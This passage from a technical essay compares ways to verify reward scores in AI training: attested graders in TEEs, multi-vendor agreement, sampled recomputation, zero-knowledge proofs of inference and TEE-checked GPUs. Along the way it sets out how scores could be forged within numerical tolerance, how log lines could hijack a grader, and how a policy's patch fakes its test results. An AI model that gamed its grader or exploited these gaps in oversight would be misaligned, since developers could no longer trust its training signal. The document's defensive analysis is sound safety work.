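Tamper-evident seals, cameras and inspections can supplement those guards and locks. An inspector might find a DDRop device left in a server, but its makers say it takes only minutes to install, so someone could remove it before each visit. Seals help more, since they can show that someone opened the case between visits. This assumes that the developer can't copy a seal and that the inspector is honest.

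The device used in TEE.fail has to be in the machine only long enough to obtain the key, which continues to work after the device is removed. Sealing a server in March therefore does not protect against the use of a key stolen in February. Tracking each machine from the factory onward would be safest and would also address tampering during delivery, but it would cost much more than checking a signature.

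### Several vendors side by side

The developer could also avoid depending on a single chip maker by sending each attempt to one grader on Intel hardware and another on AMD hardware. The training program would accept a score only if both graders return valid signed records with the same value. Someone who can forge only Intel's reports could then block a score but not change it.

The same arrangement makes secrets harder to keep. Each grader needs its own copy of the hidden tests and the reward model's weights, so an attacker can read them by breaking either TEE, even though changing a score requires breaking both.

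For illustration, give the attacker a 5% chance of breaking any one vendor's TEE, with each chance independent of the others:

| Arrangement | Chance of forging a score | Chance of stealing the secrets |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 5% | 5% |
| Two vendors, both must agree | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three vendors, all must agree | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| Three vendors, two must agree | 0.73% | 14.3% |

The last arrangement keeps training going if one vendor's machines fail or an attacker blocks them, but it gives up some protection against forgery and doesn't make the secrets any safer.

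This calculation assumes that the two vendors' TEEs fail independently, which is doubtful. TEE.fail and DDRop both affected Intel and AMD, because both companies encrypt server memory in ways that leave similar gaps. If there is a 2% chance that one attack breaks both vendors' TEEs, the chance of forging a score under the two-vendor arrangement is at least 2%, eight times the figure in the table. Placing the machines in buildings with different operators would help against physical attacks, but not against a faulty library that both graders load, or a flaw in NVIDIA GPUs if both reward models run on them.

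Encrypting the weights and dividing the key among the vendors doesn't solve the secrecy problem, because each TEE needs the decrypted weights to run the model. The developer could instead give the hidden tests to one vendor's TEE and let the others check everything else, but then the hidden test results depend on that one vendor.

Which risk matters more depends on the grader. A developer that discovers a forged score can regrade the attempts, though it may have to repeat some training, but it can't take back leaked weights. A single well-guarded TEE may therefore be better for a grader with a valuable reward model. A program that checks formal proofs has no secrets to leak, so a developer could run it on every vendor's hardware.

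## Checking scores by recomputation or proof

An auditor who doesn't trust the chip can check the scores directly. Conditions A, B and C matter because together they ensure that the recorded score is the one the approved grader gives for the recorded input. Anyone with the grader and the input can test this by running the grader again.

### Rechecking a random sample

Suppose a developer has graded a million attempts and gives the auditor the grader, the reward model and the logged inputs. Rerunning everything would double the cost of grading, so the auditor picks *k* attempts at random. If someone altered a fraction *f* of the scores, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered score is

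1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

With *f* = 1% and *k* = 300, this is about 95%. The size of the run hardly matters, so 300 rechecks would work almost as well for a billion scores. The developer must commit to all the scores before learning which ones the auditor will check, for example by publishing the root of a hash tree over the score records. Otherwise the developer could correct only those scores.

The method is much less likely to detect a few well-chosen alterations. Suppose only 20 of the million attempts store passwords unencrypted, and an intruder raises the scores of those 20. A sample of 300 has a 0.6% chance of including one of them, and the auditor would need to recheck about 139,000 attempts to reach 95%. Yet those 20 scores may be the policy's only training signal about storing passwords. An auditor worried about passwords can search the inputs for them and recheck all 20 matches, but this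 requires knowing what to look for.

A rerun can also repeat a fault. If a very long line in a test log hijacks the approved grader, the same line will probably hijack the auditor's copy and produce the same false score. A separately written program for reading the logs would be less likely to fail the same way.

### Why two honest reruns can differ

A grading script normally gives the same result every time, unless a test depends on timing. A reward model may not, because computers round floating-point results, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Starting from 1.00 and adding 0.004 twice gives 1.00, because each sum is rounded back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding 1.00 then gives 1.01.

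A GPU adds thousands of numbers at each step of a model, and the order may change with the number of inputs it processes together. The same token can therefore get slightly different values depending on which other requests share its batch, as *CoRun* (2026) explains. *DiFR* (2025) adds that in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the other inputs in the batch can also affect which parameters the model uses. Higher precision reduces these differences but doesn't guarantee that they disappear, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

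Some GPU routines always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch. *DiFR* notes that with these routines and a fixed model, software and GPU type, a verifier can require an exact match. But the routines can be slow. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, they cut the whole server's output by 56%. *CoRun* avoids some of this slowdown by controlling how the server groups requests and padding the groups. *Vosti* (2026) points out that repeatable results also require the server's scheduler and its cache of earlier results to supply the routines with the same data each time.

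A reward model's output should be easier to reproduce exactly than a chat service's. The developer can grade attempts in fixed batches, record which attempts were in each batch, and let the auditor rerun those batches on the same type of GPU. A judge that writes out its reasoning needs more care, because a tiny numerical difference can change one word and then every word after it.

### What an adversary can hide in the tolerance

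An auditor with different hardware has to allow for small differences in the reward model's ratings. Suppose honestly computed ratings differ by up to 0.002, so the auditor accepts any difference up to that size. In the bug-fixing formula, a difference of 0.002 changes the score by only 0.0004, which looks harmless.

A small change to one rating may do harm if the training program divides by the spread of the scores. Suppose four attempts at a task all pass the tests and all get a rating of 0.6, so each scores 0.92. An intruder adds 0.002 to one rating, which raises that score to 0.9204. The mean is now 0.9201, and the standard deviation is about 0.00017. After the program subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the favoured attempt counts as +1.73 and the others as −0.58. The program would calculate the same values if one attempt had scored 1 and the others 0. Some training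 programs add a small constant to the divisor, which weakens the effect.

Accidental rounding errors are amplified in the same way, but they shouldn't consistently favour one kind of behaviour. An auditor can look for a pattern across many rechecks, such as ratings that are always slightly too high for code with a certain comment.

Another option is to compare the model's intermediate values as well as its final number. *TOPLOC* records a compact hash of these values, designed to tolerate small numerical differences. In its own tests, it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms, across several types of GPU. This would probably expose a substituted reward model, but not an intruder who lets the right model finish and then adds 0.002 to its rating.

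### Proving a rating without rerunning the model

To recompute a score, an auditor needs the reward model's weights. A cryptographic proof can remove that requirement. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, such as the root of a hash tree, and attaches to each score a proof that the committed model produced it from a given input. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

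Many of these systems turn the model's calculation into equations between polynomials, which the auditor tests at random points. Suppose the honest calculation gives *x*² and a dishonest prover substitutes 3*x* − 2. In arithmetic modulo 101, the two agree only at *x* = 1 and *x* = 2, so a random point exposes the substitution 99 times in 101. Real systems choose from far more points. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws them from about 2¹²⁴ values and reports that a false proof has about a 1 in 2¹⁰³ chance of passing per try.

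Modular arithmetic treats some different integers as equal. Modulo 101, for example, −9 and 92 are the same number, so a prover could present a rating of −9 as 92. Sable works modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion and adds limits that keep the quantities in its equations below that prime.

The proof also needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, which ordinary floating-point inference doesn't provide. Sable therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. For the language model Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version had the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3% of positions. Two other models lost up to 1.7 percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics after this conversion. Solberg tested models that write text, so the size of the effect on a reward model's ratings is unknown.

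The developer would have to train on the whole-number model's ratings, because a proof about those ratings doesn't verify the original model's. The two models' outputs can differ, as Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, shows. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the most likely tokens of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position.

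The whole-number version also has no defined result if an intermediate value leaves its permitted range. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of real text or in 160 sequences chosen to cause trouble. But a dishonest developer could claim that an unwelcome attempt had no valid rating, and an auditor without the weights couldn't check the claim.

An auditor who relies on a proof has to trust the hash function, the program that checks the proof and the commitment to the weights, but not any chip the developer uses. As with a reference value, somebody still has to test the model behind that commitment. The checking program can also be wrong. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team proved its protocol secure with the proof assistant Lean but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version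 and the running code all match.

### What proofs cost

Proofs of large models were impractical until recently and still take a lot of computation. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf, a system that predates Anthropic's FlashProve, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic tested FlashProve on the same model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed another earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) ran a prover on ordinary processor cores, which took almost nine minutes even for a small model.

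| Prover | Model | Input | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One inference | 388 seconds |
| DeepProve, on 32 CPU threads | GPT-2 Large (under 1 billion parameters) | 16 tokens | 525 seconds |
| FlashProve, on one H100 | Llama 4 Maverick (17 billion of 400 billion parameters active per token) | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds per request, in batches |
| Sable, on one RTX PRO 6000 | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |

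Sable's figure is the most useful guide for a reward model, because a patch with its log and explanation may not fit within FlashProve's 1,024-token limit. Solberg, who works at MoonMath.ai, says a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number model. But a reward model only has to read its input. A standard 8-bit version of the same language model reads 4,096 tokens in 0.46 seconds on the same GPU, and the proof takes about 200 times as long as that.

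Proving a million ratings would cost $64,000 at Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per proof, and would occupy one GPU for almost three years. The proofs would take up about 140 terabytes, and checking them would take 220 days on one processor core. Proving ratings from a 70-billion-parameter reward model might cost roughly twice as much.

Each of Sable's proofs also reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the whole model. A run with a million attempts would produce that many after rating about 2% of them. FlashProve hides the weights, but the developer has to make a new commitment after about 16 million requests. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that it says has no such limit.

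A developer could combine proofs with sampling. After the developer commits to every score, the auditor picks 300 at random and asks for proofs of only those. At Sable's price, the 300 proofs cost $19, while rerunning the ordinary model 300 times costs about 10 cents of GPU time. With a prover that hides the weights, the developer could keep the reward model secret, and the auditor would still have a 95% chance of detecting tampering if 1% of the scores had been altered.

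These provers cover only the neural network. The auditor would have to rerun the tests and the formula separately, which takes little compute but requires access to any hidden tests.

Proving that the training program used the scores correctly (condition E) is harder still. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite overheads of 518 to 4,200 times the training time for logistic regression, a very simple statistical model. Newer systems reduce the work by proving less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers training that updates only a small set of added parameters, and takes 17 to 31 seconds per step. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes 41 to 59 seconds to prove one forward pass through a model with one to two billion parameters on a 512-token test input.

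### A small trusted processor that checks a fast GPU

Another design needs less computation and still trusts some hardware, but removes the GPU from the trusted computing base. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents this design for training with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one person's data can affect a model. The method calculates a weight change for each example, limits its size, averages the results and adds random noise. The noise makes the model worse, so a company might secretly leave it out.

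A TEE on an ordinary processor holds the random seeds, the weights and the state of the training algorithm. An untrusted GPU does the heavy calculation. Each training step works as follows:

1. The GPU calculates the average change for a batch of examples and commits to it.
2. The TEE rejects the result immediately if it is larger than the rules allow.
3. The TEE secretly decides, with probability *p*, whether to recheck this step.
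4. The TEE releases the seed for the noise, and both sides update their copies of the weights.
5. If the TEE chose the step for rechecking, it repeats the GPU's calculation in the background.

The TEE certifies the model only after every recheck has succeeded. The GPU commits to its result before the TEE randomly chooses which steps to recheck, so it can't be set up to compute only those steps correctly. If the GPU falsifies *M* steps and the TEE rechecks each step with probability *p*, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴹ. With *p* = 10%, this is 99.5% for 50 falsified steps but only 41% for five.

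Ge and colleagues accept that a few dishonest steps may go undetected. When they simulated 50 manipulated steps, the model's performance improved by less than one point on five of six tasks and by about 2.3 points on the other. But in their worst-case calculation, manipulated steps that all target one person's data could weaken that person's privacy guarantee by a factor of hundreds. The 20 altered password scores pose a similar problem because a few changes can matter a great deal if they all have the same target.

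The design also limits what an adversary can hide in the numerical tolerance. When a recheck finds a small difference, the TEE adds it to a running total and stops training if the total gets too high. If the difference is unusually large, the TEE repeats the calculation at higher precision, and it accepts only a limited number of these cases. For the language models, Ge and colleagues calculate that the hidden differences could have about the same effect as five to ten fully forged steps. A larger total has at most a 5% chance of escaping detection.

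At *p* = 10%, the system slowed language model training by 4.4% to 14.9%. Running everything inside the processor's TEE would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. The models were small by current standards, with a few hundred million parameters at most, and training updated only a small set of added parameters.

For a grader, the GPU would run the reward model while the TEE ran the scoring script, rechecked some of the ratings and signed the score records. The TEE would have to keep up with the GPU, which is difficult for a large model. *Attestable Audits* reports a speed comparison in which a GPU was about 110 times as fast as a four-core enclave. At that ratio, rechecking 10% of the ratings would take 11 such enclaves per GPU, and 1% would take about one.

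### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the auditor must trust | Approximate cost | Who can see the weights | Conditions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested grader in a TEE | The processor, the GPU and their physical security | 1% to 40% slower on a recent GPU | Nobody outside the TEE | A to C |
| Recomputing a random sample | The auditor's own machine | 10 cents for 300 ratings | The auditor | A to C, but likely to miss rare alterations |
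| A proof for every rating | Cryptography and the checking program | 200 times an ordinary run | Nobody but the developer, if the proof hides them | A to C, for the reward model only |
| A processor TEE that rechecks a GPU | The processor and its physical security, but not the GPU | 4% to 15% in training small models | Whoever controls the GPU | A to C, and E if it also runs the training, but may miss rare alterations |

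The physical attacks on TEEs described earlier don't affect recomputation or proofs. Recomputation is the better choice if the developer will show the auditor the reward model. If not, proving a random sample of scores is feasible, provided the whole-number model rates attempts well enough to train on.

None of these methods establishes condition D, because none of them checks the logged input. An auditor could rerun the tests on the recorded patch, which would expose a log that an administrator had invented. But the patch in attempt 17 would fake its test results again, so the auditor would calculate the same false score.
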